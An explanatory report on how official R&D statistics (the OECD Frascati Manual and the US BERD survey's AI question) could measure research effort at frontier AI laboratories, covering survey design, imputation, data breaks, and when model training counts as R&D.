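# Measuring global frontier AI research effort with official statistics methods

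## Research effort at the AI frontier and how statisticians count research

Research effort in artificial intelligence (AI) is the quantity of labour and computing power that organisations devote to improving AI systems over a period, usually a year. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few organisations that build them. No statistical office publishes a yearly figure for research effort in frontier AI. Governments publish yearly figures for research and development (R&D) in general, which they have collected for more than sixty years under common international rules called the Frascati Manual. Anyone who wants a yearly series for frontier AI has to build it from government R&D surveys, company accounts, counts of scientific papers, or a new kind of report.

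### Why a forecaster wants the series

AI developers improve their models partly by finding algorithms that need less computing power to reach a given level of performance. Forecasters call this growth in algorithmic efficiency and want to know how much of it a given amount of research produces. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the return to research as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A ratio of 1 means that each doubling of effort has gone with a doubling of efficiency. The ratio matters most to people who ask whether AI systems that help with AI research could speed up progress without any further growth in staff or chips.

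Several researchers have estimated the numerator of the ratio. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain in efficiency each year, though the estimates they collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The denominator is less well measured. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) measures growth in research input by staff growth alone, at about 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI and 2.4-fold across AI laboratories. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) counts only the computing power used for experiments, because it assumes that research runs short of computing power before it runs short of people.

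The estimated return to research depends on how effort is measured. If efficiency triples each year while staff grows 2.3-fold, the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 2.3, or about 1.3. If effort is measured instead by the total number of AI chips, for which Cunningham and colleagues cite estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year, the return is about 0.9. A return above 1 means that efficiency has grown faster than effort. Both measures are proxies, because nobody has a data series for research effort itself.

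### Money, inputs and results

Research effort is the quantity of labor and computing that goes into research, though people often use the word "effort" to mean spending or progress. Spending is price times quantity. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on researchers and computing one year and $2 billion the next. Its effort has doubled if pay and computing prices stayed the same, but has not changed if it has the same staff and chips and a bidding war doubled what both cost. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in practice computing gets cheaper quickly while wages do not, and that no existing price index fits this mixture.

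Progress is separate from effort, because a laboratory can work hard for a year and find little. Progress also depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the move from an older type of neural network to the transformer, and a new balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes improve efficiency more in larger models. Some of what looks like a steady flow of discoveries may therefore result from training with more computing power. A forecaster who inferred effort from progress would also be reasoning in a circle, because the ratio is meant to compare the two.

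Counts of finished models have the same defect. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, part of the Stanford University institute's yearly AI Index, counts 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025 and 35 from Chinese ones. These counts come from a hand-picked list that is not a census, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Even a full census would not show how many researchers and chips each model took.

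### What a frontier laboratory uses

In late 2026 the main frontier laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet. Meta and xAI, now the AI division of SpaceX, also train large general-purpose models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are some months behind.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of frontier AI researchers as a sequence of tasks: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Designing an experiment includes writing code and gathering data. Running one may involve spreading it over many machines and watching for signs of failure.

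All this takes research compute, which is the computing power used for experiments and for training models, but not for serving customers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains that nobody can develop or validate a new algorithm without trying it out. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. On that estimate, an outsider who added up the training runs of released models would miss 90% of the total.

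The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists computing power, algorithmic advances and data as the three inputs to frontier progress. Algorithmic advances are what researchers produce with their time and computing, so a measure of effort should count them as results. Data is an input but is harder to classify. Laboratories obtain much of it by paying people to write or label it, or by having models generate it, and that part counts as labour and computing. Licence fees for existing text are an exception because they buy no new research work. Hardly any estimates exist of what laboratories spend on data.

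The distinction between labour and computing is changing. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running finished models that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues treat such computing as an input separate from human researchers and experiments, but found no data on its share of any laboratory's spending.

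### How the Frascati Manual works

In June 1963 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, met with national experts in Frascati, near Rome, and produced a standard practice for surveys of R&D. The current rules are in the seventh edition, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). They are not binding, since the experts agree on them by consensus, but some countries have written the manual's definition of research into law. Since 2008, the international rules for national accounts, which are used to calculate gross domestic product, have also used the definition to record research as investment.

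The Manual defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge", together with work to find new uses for knowledge that already exists. An activity has to meet five criteria, all of them at once:

- Novel: it aims at new findings, which for a company means findings not already in use in its industry.
- Creative: it rests on original ideas, so routine changes to a product do not qualify.
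- Uncertain: nobody can fix the outcome, the cost or the time in advance.
- Systematic: someone plans it, budgets for it and keeps records.
- Transferable or reproducible: someone writes the results down, so that other researchers could use or repeat them.

Training a large AI model is hard to classify under several of the OECD's criteria for research. The OECD expects companies to protect their results, and secret work still counts as long as colleagues inside the firm could continue it from the records. In principle, this gives a research survey an advantage over a count of publications, because the survey can include research by laboratories that publish nothing.

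Research money often passes through several organizations, so statisticians have to decide where to count it. The OECD recommends counting it where the research is done. Statisticians ask each performer how much it spent on research and who funded it. Performers know what they spent the money on and in which year, and this method counts each project only once. The sum over all performers in a country is its gross domestic expenditure on R&D, the main figure for international comparison. It includes research funded from abroad and excludes research that residents fund abroad. Spending on Google DeepMind's researchers in London therefore counts toward the British total, even if the money comes from California, and a world figure has to be added up country by country.

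By the same logic, the Manual separates research that an organisation performs itself (intramural) from research that it buys from others (extramural). If a laboratory pays a university $5 million for a study, the university reports $5 million of research performed and the laboratory reports only that it funded the work. The laboratory's total still includes supplies and general services that support its own projects, as well as the cost of outside consultants who join its research teams. The OECD admits that buying research can be hard to distinguish from buying help with research.

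The intramural total consists of current costs and capital expenditure. Current costs cover what is used up within the year: salaries, bonuses and stock options, materials, and rent for buildings or equipment. Capital expenditure goes on assets that last longer, such as land, laboratories, machinery and some software. Under the Manual, a company reports the full price of such an asset in the year it buys it and leaves out later depreciation, because including it would count the same asset twice. A laboratory therefore reports its chips as a current cost if it rents them and as capital expenditure if it buys them, even when the experiments are identical.

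Statisticians count research personnel in two ways. A headcount includes everyone who makes an appreciable contribution to research. A full-time equivalent weights each person by the share of a working year they spend on it, so an employee who gives 30% of a full-time year to research counts as 0.3, and one who gives 40% of their time for half a year counts as 0.2. The OECD prefers full-time equivalents for comparing countries. No one can count for more than one, so an engineer who works eighty-hour weeks at a frontier laboratory adds no more to the figures than a colleague on a normal contract. Both measures exclude software, so the work of an AI agent that writes research code appears only as a cost.

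The Manual sorts performers into four sectors: business enterprise, government, higher education, and private non-profit organisations. Almost all frontier AI research falls in the business enterprise sector.

### The scale of the figures

R&D performed in the United States came to $937 billion in 2023, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal agency responsible for these surveys. Businesses performed $722 billion of it, or about 77%, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. That release also shows that American practice departs from the Manual on capital, since the $722 billion includes depreciation on research assets and excludes the $38 billion that companies spent on new ones.

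The same companies had 2.1 million research staff by headcount and 2 million in full-time equivalents. A laboratory with 5,000 research staff would make up about 0.25% of that workforce, and a smaller share of the worldwide total. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) puts 2024 R&D spending, adjusted for comparability, at $1.009 trillion in the United States and $1.028 trillion in China. Together, the two countries account for 59% of the world total.

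### Three tests for any method

Statisticians designed this system to describe whole economies. Using it, or any substitute for it, to follow a handful of laboratories raises three questions.

For its 2023 business survey, NCSES sampled 46,000 companies to represent 1,157,000, and 71% of the sampled companies still in scope gave a complete response. Statisticians can estimate some missing answers from similar companies when they calculate a national total, but very few companies are similar to OpenAI. A single missing or misclassified return could therefore greatly distort a figure for frontier AI, and a published figure based on three or four firms may reveal what each of them spends.

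A measure of research effort needs quantities of both labour and research compute, excluding the staff and machines that serve customers. The Manual provides a quantity for labour but only a cost for computing. Even the costs depend on how companies interpret the definition of R&D. In the 2023 survey, some respondents began excluding spending that did not qualify. The yearly increase in American R&D, after inflation, fell from about $40 billion in 2022 to about $10 billion in 2023, and NCSES warns that the reporting change has made the later figures less comparable with the earlier ones. Part of the apparent slowdown came from this change in reporting rather than from a change in research.

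The surveys are slow by the standards of AI, although the OECD counts timeliness among the duties of those who gather the data. NCSES released the national total for 2023 on 27 February 2026, almost 26 months after the year ended, along with an estimate for 2024 that relies heavily on companies' own projections. Over 26 months, a staff growing 2.3-fold a year becomes about six times as large, and a chip stock growing 3.3-fold a year becomes about thirteen times as large.

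## The US business research survey and its question on AI

The official figures for business R&D in the United States come from the Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey. The Census Bureau runs it every year with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), and the series goes back, under several names, to 1953. The agencies added questions about AI in the 2018 round, so there is now an official yearly figure for what companies spend on AI research, which was $65 billion for 2023. More than half of that amount comes from statisticians' estimates and adjustments, because many companies did not supply the number.

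### From the business register to the sample

The Census Bureau's Business Register is a database of more than 8.7 million American workplaces with paid employees, compiled from tax returns, the economic census and the bureau's other surveys. For BERD, the bureau groups these workplaces into companies and removes nonprofits, farms, schools, public bodies and any company with fewer than ten employees in the United States. This left 1,157,000 companies in the 2023 round.

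Hardly any of these companies do research. NCSES had a record of past R&D for about 32,000 of them. The 2023 sample of 46,000 companies included 21,000 from that group and 25,000 from the rest. Larger companies are generally more likely to be selected. Statisticians measure size by past R&D if they can find a figure from the last five years in an earlier survey return, a financial database or the research expenses the company reported to the tax authority. Otherwise, they use payroll.

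The survey always includes the companies with the largest research budgets or payrolls. It weights each company's answers by one divided by the company's chance of selection. A company certain to be selected has a weight of 1 and represents only itself, while one with a one-in-20 chance has a weight of 20 and represents itself and 19 others. This suits frontier AI better than a purely random sample would, because a company the size of Alphabet gets the form every year.

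Large companies can still be missing from the list. In 2023 the statisticians found that 100 large research performers from the previous year's sample were not in the new one, mostly because of mergers and restructurings, and sent those companies the form anyway.

### What the Census Bureau asks about AI

The U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey* (2024) is the questionnaire for the latest round. It goes to one coordinator in each company, who collects figures from accountants, research managers and the human resources department. The bureau expects the form to take 2 hours and 37 minutes on average. The law requires companies to respond, but they may give estimates.

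The AI question is in a section for people who know the technical side of the company's research. The coordinator first copies over the cost of the R&D that the company both paid for and carried out in the United States. The bureau then asks what percentage of that amount "was for artificial intelligence (AI)". It later asks for the same percentage of the research that the company carried out but others paid for. The published dollar figures come from applying these percentages to the research totals.

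The form describes AI as "a branch of computer science and engineering devoted to making machines intelligent". It defines intelligence as the ability to perceive, analyse, decide on a response and act appropriately. The longer definition that NCSES publishes covers speech recognition, machine vision, machine learning, biometrics, text analytics and natural language generation, and its examples include recommender systems and sales forecasting. A supermarket chain that builds a better model of milk demand is therefore doing AI research in the same sense as OpenAI, provided that the work qualifies as R&D.

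Respondents can easily give a percentage, but few companies keep accounts that would show whether 20% or 25% is correct. For a company with a research budget of $10 billion, that difference is $500 million. Respondents may also count the same project under several technologies. A frontier laboratory could truthfully report that all of its research was AI and that all of it was software. The National Science Board gives $302 billion for software research in 2023 and the $65 billion for AI, but nobody can meaningfully add or subtract these figures because the form has no question about the overlap.

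Companies that spend less than $1 million of their own money on R&D skip the main AI question, so any figure for their AI research is an estimate.

### How statisticians fill the gaps

In 2023, 28% of the companies surveyed did not respond and another 1% gave too little information to use, which leaves the response rate of 71%. That rate counts every company equally, regardless of size. NCSES also calculates a coverage rate that weights companies by size. On this measure, respondents accounted for 94% of the group with known past research and 67% of the group without, so most of the known research performers that did not respond were small.

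Other companies return the form with blanks. Several hundred automated checks flag arithmetic errors, contradictions and unusual values, and analysts contact companies about them. If a large company still does not supply a number, an analyst fills it in from the company's website, its annual report or government records. These sources usually give total R&D but seldom the share that went to AI.

A program fills in most other blanks with estimates (imputation), often using a ratio from the company's own return in the previous year or from similar companies. Suppose a company put 20% of a $1 billion research budget into AI last year, then spent $1.5 billion on research this year and left the AI question blank. Applying the old ratio gives $300 million, but if the extra $500 million all went into AI, the correct figure is $700 million. This method will tend to underestimate AI research when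 AI's share of research is rising quickly.

When a company doesn't respond and the statisticians have no basis for estimating its figures, they group it with similar companies and increase the weights of those that responded until they account for the past size of the whole group. For example, a group might contain three companies that each used to spend $1 billion on research. One is a laboratory that works only on AI, and it doesn't respond. The other two each report $100 million of AI research, so their weights go up by half and the estimate for the group is $300 million. If the laboratory still spends $1 billion, the true figure is $1.2 billion. Analysts would probably pursue such a large company before using this method, but the example shows how much the estimate can depend on one company's response.

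Imputation and reweighting accounted for 30% of the estimate for total business R&D in 2023 and more than 50% of the estimate for AI. The companies that responded made up 94% of known research performers by size, so most of the difference probably comes from companies that returned the form but left the AI question blank. NCSES puts the same warning flag on its estimates for AI and company-funded software research, but not on the one for biotechnology. Companies may not track AI or software as a separate cost.

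### The AI series, 2020 to 2023

NCSES publishes the AI figure by industry and company size in a table in each year's results, *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. The 2020 and 2021 figures below come from the editions for those years. The 2023 total is the sum of two amounts in NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*.

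| Year | AI research | Paid for by the company | Paid for by others | Growth on previous year | Share of all business R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20.6 billion | $18.6 billion | $2.0 billion | n/a | 3.8% |
| 2021 | $28.9 billion | $25.3 billion | $3.6 billion | 40% | 4.8% |
| 2022 | $37.0 billion | $33.4 billion | $3.6 billion | 28% | 5.4% |
| 2023 | $64.8 billion | $62.4 billion | $2.4 billion | 75% | 9.0% |

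In all four years more than half of the AI estimate came from imputation and reweighting.

In 2022 the information industry, which includes software publishers, data centres and internet companies, did 43% of the AI research. Manufacturers did 33%, and professional and scientific services did 17%. Makers of semiconductors and other electronic components alone accounted for $5.1 billion, more than software publishers at $3.8 billion. The National Science Board puts the 2023 shares at 60% for the information industry and 26% for manufacturing. NCSES assigns each company to the industry in which it does the most domestic research, so all of a large company's AI spending can move to another industry if its main line of research changes.

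A few large companies do most of the spending on AI research. NCSES estimates that 3,960 companies did AI research in 2022. More than half had fewer than 50 employees, and together they accounted for 3.5% of AI research spending. About 90 companies with at least 10,000 employees accounted for two-thirds. The share spent by companies with 25,000 or more employees rose from 37% in 2020 to 48% in 2022.

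Within the smaller groups, the numbers swing too much to be easily believed as changes in research. AI research at companies with 100 to 249 employees fell from $3.3 billion in 2020 to $1.1 billion in 2021, while the total rose by 40%. At companies with 5,000 to 9,999 employees, it rose from $1.4 billion to $3.9 billion, then fell to $1.9 billion. A single company could cause swings like these by growing into the next size group, or by answering the question one year and not the next.

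### How much of the 2023 jump is growth

Spending on AI research increased by $27.8 billion from 2022 to 2023, while spending on all business R&D increased by $30.2 billion. If these figures are taken literally, AI accounted for more than 90% of the growth in American business research.

The change in what companies reported as R&D that year lowered the 2023 figures, so it doesn't explain the increase in AI dollars. If a company removed routine software work from its research total and kept the same AI percentage, its AI figure fell. If it removed only work unrelated to AI and recalculated the percentage, its AI figure stayed the same and AI's share of its research rose. The change can explain part of the rise in AI's share from 5.4% to 9.0%, but it makes the increase in dollars more puzzling.

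Nobody outside the agencies can correct for the break. NCSES calls the effect on total R&D meaningful but gives no dollar amount, and it will not revise the figures for 2022 and earlier. The slowdown in R&D growth gives a rough idea of the effect's possible size. Gowder's *Growth in real business R&D expenditures comes to a halt in 2023* puts the average yearly increase in business R&D between 2018 and 2022 at $59 billion. The increase in 2023 was about $30 billion smaller. If the reporting change caused even half of that shortfall, the effect would be about $15 billion, which is large compared with an AI total of $65 billion.

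AI research in the information industry rose by about $23 billion in 2023, but the industry's total R&D rose by only about $13 billion, from $182 billion to $195 billion. At least $10 billion of the AI increase was therefore not matched by an increase in total R&D. Companies may have moved staff from other projects to AI, which would be real growth in AI effort. They may also have relabelled existing work as AI in the year after ChatGPT appeared, or removed other software work from their totals. Imputation could also have contributed, if a few large companies answered the AI question for the first time and their high reported figures replaced low estimates.

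If spending on AI research had kept growing at its average pace from 2020 to 2022, about 34% a year, it would have reached roughly $50 billion in 2023. The published figure is $15 billion higher. AI research almost certainly grew faster in 2023, given how much money companies were moving into the field, but the survey can't show how much of that $15 billion was new work.

### The missing figure for 2024

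NCSES published the full 2023 tables in September 2025, about 20 months after the year ended, and scheduled the next release for 29 October 2026. SSTI, an American organisation that follows regional technology policy, puts total business R&D for 2024 at $765 billion in *Business R&D expenditures, 2008-2024*, but gives no AI figure for that year. The latest AI figure in the series is therefore still the $65 billion for 2023.

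The 2024 R&D total is little help in estimating the missing figure for AI research. That figure would be $69 billion if AI's share had stayed at 9.0%, but $113 billion if AI research had grown by another 75%. Companies' forecasts are not a reliable guide either. Businesses in the 2023 NCSES survey expected to perform $815 billion of R&D in 2024, $50 billion more than the actual total.

NCSES has probably lowered its 2023 total since first publishing it as $722 billion. SSTI reports growth of 6.9% in 2024, but the 2024 total of $765 billion is only 6.0% above that first figure. NCSES accepts corrections from companies for about a year after it publishes each year's data.

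### Why $65 billion is not a frontier figure

Most of the companies in the AI total do not build general-purpose models. In 2022 the total included $1.2 billion from aerospace firms, $0.9 billion from finance and insurance, and $0.8 billion from the car industry. The $5.1 billion from makers of electronic components may include designing the chips that AI laboratories need, which is not work on the models themselves. NCSES has no category that separates OpenAI's research from the rest of the total.

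The $65 billion total also leaves out frontier research abroad, because the AI question applies only to work done in the United States. American companies paid for and performed $137 billion of R&D in other countries in 2023, including Google DeepMind's research in London, and the form has no question about how much of it was AI. The survey does not cover Chinese laboratories' research, except for anything they do through American subsidiaries.

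Even in the United States, the figure is given only in dollars, not in staff or computing. The U.S. Census Bureau asks each company for its research staff by occupation, sex, state and country, but not by technology. The form has no separate line for computing, and the cost of owned chips is counted mainly through depreciation. American business R&D in 2023 cost roughly $370,000 per full-time equivalent worker. At that rate, $65 billion would pay for about 175,000 people, or 35 laboratories with 5,000 research staff each. AI researchers and their computing cost more than average, so the real number of people is surely lower, but it would still be far more than the frontier laboratories employ.

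The growth rates also differ. AI research in the survey roughly tripled from 2020 to 2023, while staff at AI laboratories has been growing about 2.4-fold a year, according to one estimate that forecasters use. A forecaster who used the BERD series as a proxy for frontier effort would therefore understate how fast that effort grew and overstate what each unit of it achieved.

### A new laboratory

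Having fewer than ten employees is one of several reasons a start-up can fall outside the survey. If it has eight, for example, its coordinator enters that number near the start of the form and sends it back without answering the rest. NCSES's *Annual Business Survey* (2026) covers companies with one to nine employees instead, though its results for 2023 did not appear until August 2026. According to NCSES's *Domestic R&D performed by the company, by selected industry and company size*, 17,777 of these companies did $5.9 billion of research in 2023, less than 1% of the BERD total. A laboratory that trains large models is unlikely to stay under ten people for long, so the staff threshold should exclude very little research from a frontier series.

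The Annual Business Survey reveals a larger uncertainty. According to NCSES's *Companies performing or funding artificial intelligence technology R&D, by company size*, about 50,400 companies did or paid for AI research in 2021. Around 15,500 of them had ten or more employees, but the BERD estimate for the same year was 3,790. Part of the difference arises because BERD leaves out companies with less than $50,000 of R&D and counts only those that do the research themselves. NCSES also warns that it designed the BERD survey to estimate dollar amounts and that BERD's company counts are less dependable. Still, a fourfold difference suggests that companies have no settled idea of what AI research is.

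The age of the register is a bigger problem for frontier AI. The Census Bureau drew up the register for the 2023 survey from 2022 records, using staff numbers from 12 March 2022 where it had them. A laboratory founded in 2023, such as Elon Musk's xAI, which began that March, could not be on it, however much it spent that year. Weighting does not correct the omission, because the weights only scale the sample up to the companies on the register. The 2024 survey was the first that could include xAI, with results due more than three and a half years after the company was founded.

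A nonprofit parent can also keep a laboratory out of BERD. When a company has both nonprofit and commercial establishments, the bureau drops the whole company if the nonprofit side has the larger payroll. For example, if a laboratory's nonprofit parent pays researchers $20 million a year and its commercial subsidiary pays $5 million, none of its research enters BERD. If the researchers then move to the subsidiary, the laboratory becomes eligible and its full spending can appear at once, though the work has not changed. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a commercial arm in 2019. Since most of its staff work for the commercial arm, it should pass the payroll test today.

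A young laboratory on the register still has to be selected for the sample. If it has no research history, its chance of selection depends on its payroll and could be as low as one in 20 for a company with fewer than 25 staff. At those odds, a selected laboratory's return is weighted by 20, so one that spends $100 million on research would add $2 billion to the AI total if selected and nothing if not. A high payroll would improve its chance, and analysts check unusual returns, but sampling is a poor way to find one very small company with a very large budget.

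### An established laboratory

For a laboratory that has been in the survey for several years, BERD has advantages that few other sources can match. Companies in the survey must answer by law whether or not they are publicly traded, so OpenAI and Anthropic have the same duty as Alphabet. The law also forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that would identify a company's answers, which appear only within larger totals. This gives private firms less reason to withhold information.

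A laboratory must split its research costs into salaries, stock-based pay, on-site contractors, leased equipment, depreciation and other items. It must also report how many researchers it employs, both as a headcount and in full-time equivalents. If the laboratory works only on AI, nearly all of these figures describe AI research, so the lack of an AI question in the staff section does not matter. Companies are legally required to supply the survey's count of research staff, unlike the information in newspaper estimates and job-site profiles.

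NCSES also measures and publishes the survey's errors, whereas estimates compiled from press reports come with no such measures. The relative standard error of total business R&D in 2023 was 0.27%, so random sampling could plausibly have shifted the $722 billion total by about $4 billion in either direction. Sampling errors and imputation rates for individual AI cells are available on request. They let users see which figures rest on companies' actual answers, but not whether the companies understood the question.

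Researchers with an approved project can use the individual survey returns at secure federal data centres. There they could count how many of the largest AI companies answered the AI question each year, and recalculate the growth from 2022 to 2023 using only companies that answered it in both years.

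## When training a model counts as research under the OECD's rules

The BERD survey measures AI research as a percentage of a company's R&D, so the result depends on what the company counted as R&D. For an AI laboratory this is mostly a question about software, which the Frascati Manual's chapter on definitions covers in seven paragraphs. In 2025 the OECD added separate guidance on software, including advice on machine learning, in which programs are trained on data, as today's AI models are. Even with that guidance, two accountants could report very different amounts of research for the same model, depending on how strict they are.

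Where companies draw this line affects how a large part of business research is counted. In 2025, firms in software, computer services and IT hardware accounted for over 60% of the R&D spending in a tracker of company reports, according to the OECD's *The case for timely business R&D data* (2026). In the United States, software projects and products containing software made up nearly 43% of business R&D in 2021.

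### From draft to guidance

An OECD committee declassified the draft of *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025) on 10 February 2025 and invited comments until 31 March. In the draft, the OECD concedes that the Manual should arguably have given software more space. The final version followed in June. The draft was a proposed annex to the Manual, while the final version is a Technical Paper that the OECD lists as complementary guidance. The OECD also now names national authorities in its call for a review of survey practice. The final version still covers machine learning projects, and statisticians should follow it wherever it differs from the draft.

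Neither version changes the definition of R&D. The OECD's experts have no plans for a full revision of the Manual, so AI work still has to meet its five criteria from 2015 to count as R&D.

### Software as an input and software as the goal

Software work can count as R&D because a research project needs it or because the project aims to produce new software. Both reasons may apply to the same project.

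For software that a project needs, the OECD proposes three questions in the draft:

1. Does the project as a whole meet the five criteria?
2. Is the software necessary, so that the project would not be viable without it?
3. Is the software only for this project? If it has other uses, the company should count only the research share of the cost.

The cost of routine software can count as research. If a laboratory writes an ordinary program to assign experiments to chips, the program's cost counts because the experiments cannot run without it. If the same program is used 60% of the time to assign customers' requests to chips, only 40% of its cost counts.

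A frontier model would usually fail the third question. The OECD suggests checking whether the software earns revenue as a product of its own. If it does, its full cost should normally not be counted as an input to research. A small model that a laboratory trains only to grade the results of its experiments would pass. To count as research, the main model, which the laboratory sells, has to qualify as the goal of a research project. Under the Manual, such a project must depend on a scientific or technological advance and aim to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty.

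### The five criteria applied to AI

Novelty is hard to judge when companies keep their methods secret, because it depends on what other companies already use. Copying and reverse engineering do not count as research. Suppose one laboratory invents a cheaper way to train models and tells nobody, and a rival works out the same method a year later. Read literally, the rule excludes the rival's work because the method is already in use. Neither the rival nor the statistician can know this, so the survey will count the work anyway. That is the right result for a measure of effort, since both laboratories used staff and chips to find the method.

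To count as creative, software has to rest on ideas that are not obvious, which is a higher standard than in copyright law, where almost any original code is protected. Under British tax guidance, which the OECD summarises in the draft, a project that combines standard technologies can be R&D if a competent professional could not readily work out how to fit the parts together. Joining an image model to a language model could qualify if the team had to discover how to train the two together, but not if it followed a published method.

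The uncertainty has to be scientific or technical, so doubt about whether customers will pay for a model doesn't count. The requirement to keep systematic records is harder to meet, because software teams often work in short cycles that mix research with product improvements, and their records may not separate the two. Amazon has cited this kind of overlap as its reason for not separating research costs in its accounts. The last criterion, transferability, is the easiest for AI work to meet, because even a failed training run leaves code and performance data that can help colleagues avoid repeating the mistake.

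### The stages of a machine learning project

The draft guidance follows an industrial standard that divides machine learning into stages. The OECD seems to have had ordinary companies in mind, since it expects most practitioners to apply existing model libraries to their own data.

Planning counts as research when it addresses technical questions, such as whether machine learning can solve the problem and whether enough data exists. Checking legal constraints does not count, although the OECD accepts that a company may need real research to anticipate a model's effect on society.

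Data preparation, such as collecting, labelling and cleaning data, counts as R&D only if it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project. A company should leave out the cost of data work that also serves its ongoing business.

Model engineering covers the design of the model, its training, and later steps such as compressing it. In most cases the OECD considers this work "at best" experimental development, meaning work that uses existing knowledge to create or improve products, even though practitioners may call it "research". The exception is a separate project that only studies how models behave. Experimental development is still R&D, so the classification mostly affects which type of R&D a frontier laboratory reports. However, training that involves nothing new could be excluded from R&D altogether, since the OECD says only "at best".

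Evaluation establishes whether the model is ready for use. The OECD compares it to phase 3 clinical trials, the last large tests before a regulator approves a drug. The Manual counts those trials as R&D by convention, but for evaluation the answer depends on whether the research needs it and what kind of uncertainty it resolves.

Deploying a model in a working system is comparable to running phase 4 clinical trials, which take place after approval. These trials count as research only if they lead to a further scientific or technological advance.

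The presumption against counting an activity as research is strongest for monitoring and maintenance. They count only if the developer has to redo the whole cycle. Building a new AI system to do the monitoring would be a separate project.

### One model under two readings

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion in a year on building and running a frontier model. The amounts below are invented and are in billions of dollars. The final training run costs much less than the experiments, in line with an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

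| Activity | Cost | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture experiments | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Data purchase | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Final training run | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Training on human feedback | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Safety evaluation | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Serving customers | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine updates | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10.0 | 3.9 | 6.5 |

Both accountants count experiments that test new designs, but they disagree about $1 billion of runs that only tune settings for the final run. The strict accountant can cite the OECD's Manual, which excludes adjusting an automatic welder until it reaches maximum speed in production. The generous accountant can cite an example from Australia's tax guidance, in which a fictional company repeatedly trains a model on different combinations of satellite and weather data to predict soil moisture. The company can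 register these rounds of training and testing as an experiment because no expert could have predicted which combination would work.

If half of the data a laboratory buys for a new model also improves a product already on sale, a strict accountant would exclude that half from R&D. A more generous one would count all of it, because the laboratory would have bought it for the new model anyway. When the research needs data labelled by an outside firm, the laboratory reports the firm's bill as part of its own R&D, but a supplier that invents a new way to generate data reports that research itself.

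The strict accountant excludes a larger share of the final training run's cost than of any other cost of building the model. Under the Manual, only the extra cost of experimental features counts as R&D when an expensive first example, such as the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, uses mostly existing technology and also provides an ordinary service. For the final run, that extra cost might be $100 million for additional measurements and test runs.

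To train a model on human feedback, a laboratory has people rate the model's answers and then trains it to produce answers they would rate highly. A strict accountant would count only the development of new feedback methods as research and treat the rest as customising a product. The instructions for the BERD survey support this view, because they exclude new software "based on known methods and applications" from R&D.

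Both accountants exclude the $100 million of safety evaluation spent on routine compliance checks. The strict one also excludes tests that only confirm that the finished model works. British tax guidance makes the same distinction, counting testing as research if the results feed back into development.

Serving customers is not research under either reading, and neither are most updates. But one update revealed a fault that sent researchers back to their experiments. The generous accountant counts that $100 million under the Manual's rule for "feedback" R&D, which covers new research on problems that appear after production begins.

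The generous total is two-thirds higher than the strict one. The final run accounts for only $0.4 billion of the $2.6 billion difference. Tuning runs, data and human feedback make up most of the rest.

A change in how a laboratory reads the rules is worse for a forecaster than a consistently strict or generous reading. If every cost in the table doubles and the reading stays strict, reported research also doubles, from $3.9 billion to $7.8 billion. If the laboratory also switches to the generous reading, reported research grows 3.3-fold, to $13 billion. With prices unchanged and algorithmic efficiency tripling, the switch would lower the estimated return to research from 1.6 to 0.9. The 2023 break in the American survey shows that companies do change their reading, though in that case they became stricter.

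The same boundary applies to staff. The OECD notes in the draft that a "researcher" can be a software engineer who leads development projects, while junior programmers and data scientists may count as technicians. Programmers who only maintain existing software do not count. If an engineer works on both experiments and the product, the company may find it hard to work out how much of that work is research. A company could easily use one boundary for its costs and another for its staff, which would make its spending per researcher mean very little.

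### Whether scaling up is research

Suppose a laboratory trains a new model with ten times the computing power of its last one but the same design and methods. On one view this is construction rather than research, because the laboratory is applying known methods at a larger scale and the run is neither novel nor uncertain. Space exploration is a precedent, since the OECD observes in the Manual that much of it may now be routine and that most of its costs are for goods and services that are not R&D. The size of the system doesn't settle the matter either. Under the British tax guidance, a company cannot rely on the complexity of the whole system and has to show that established methods of assembly would not have been enough.

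An example in the OECD's Frascati Manual supports counting a full training run as R&D. Chemists who have optimised a reaction in the laboratory then try to make the polymer on a larger scale, and the Manual classes that work as experimental development, which is a type of R&D. A prototype also remains R&D until testing and any necessary changes are complete. An AI laboratory can only test the full model after training it, so on this view the training run builds the prototype. Similarly, phase 3 trials count as R&D even though the drug has already been through two rounds of testing in people.

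Under the Frascati Manual, a pilot plant can sell everything it makes and still count as R&D, but only while its primary purpose is not commercial. This rule gives limited support for counting the training of a frontier laboratory's main model as R&D, because the laboratory trains that model largely to sell it.

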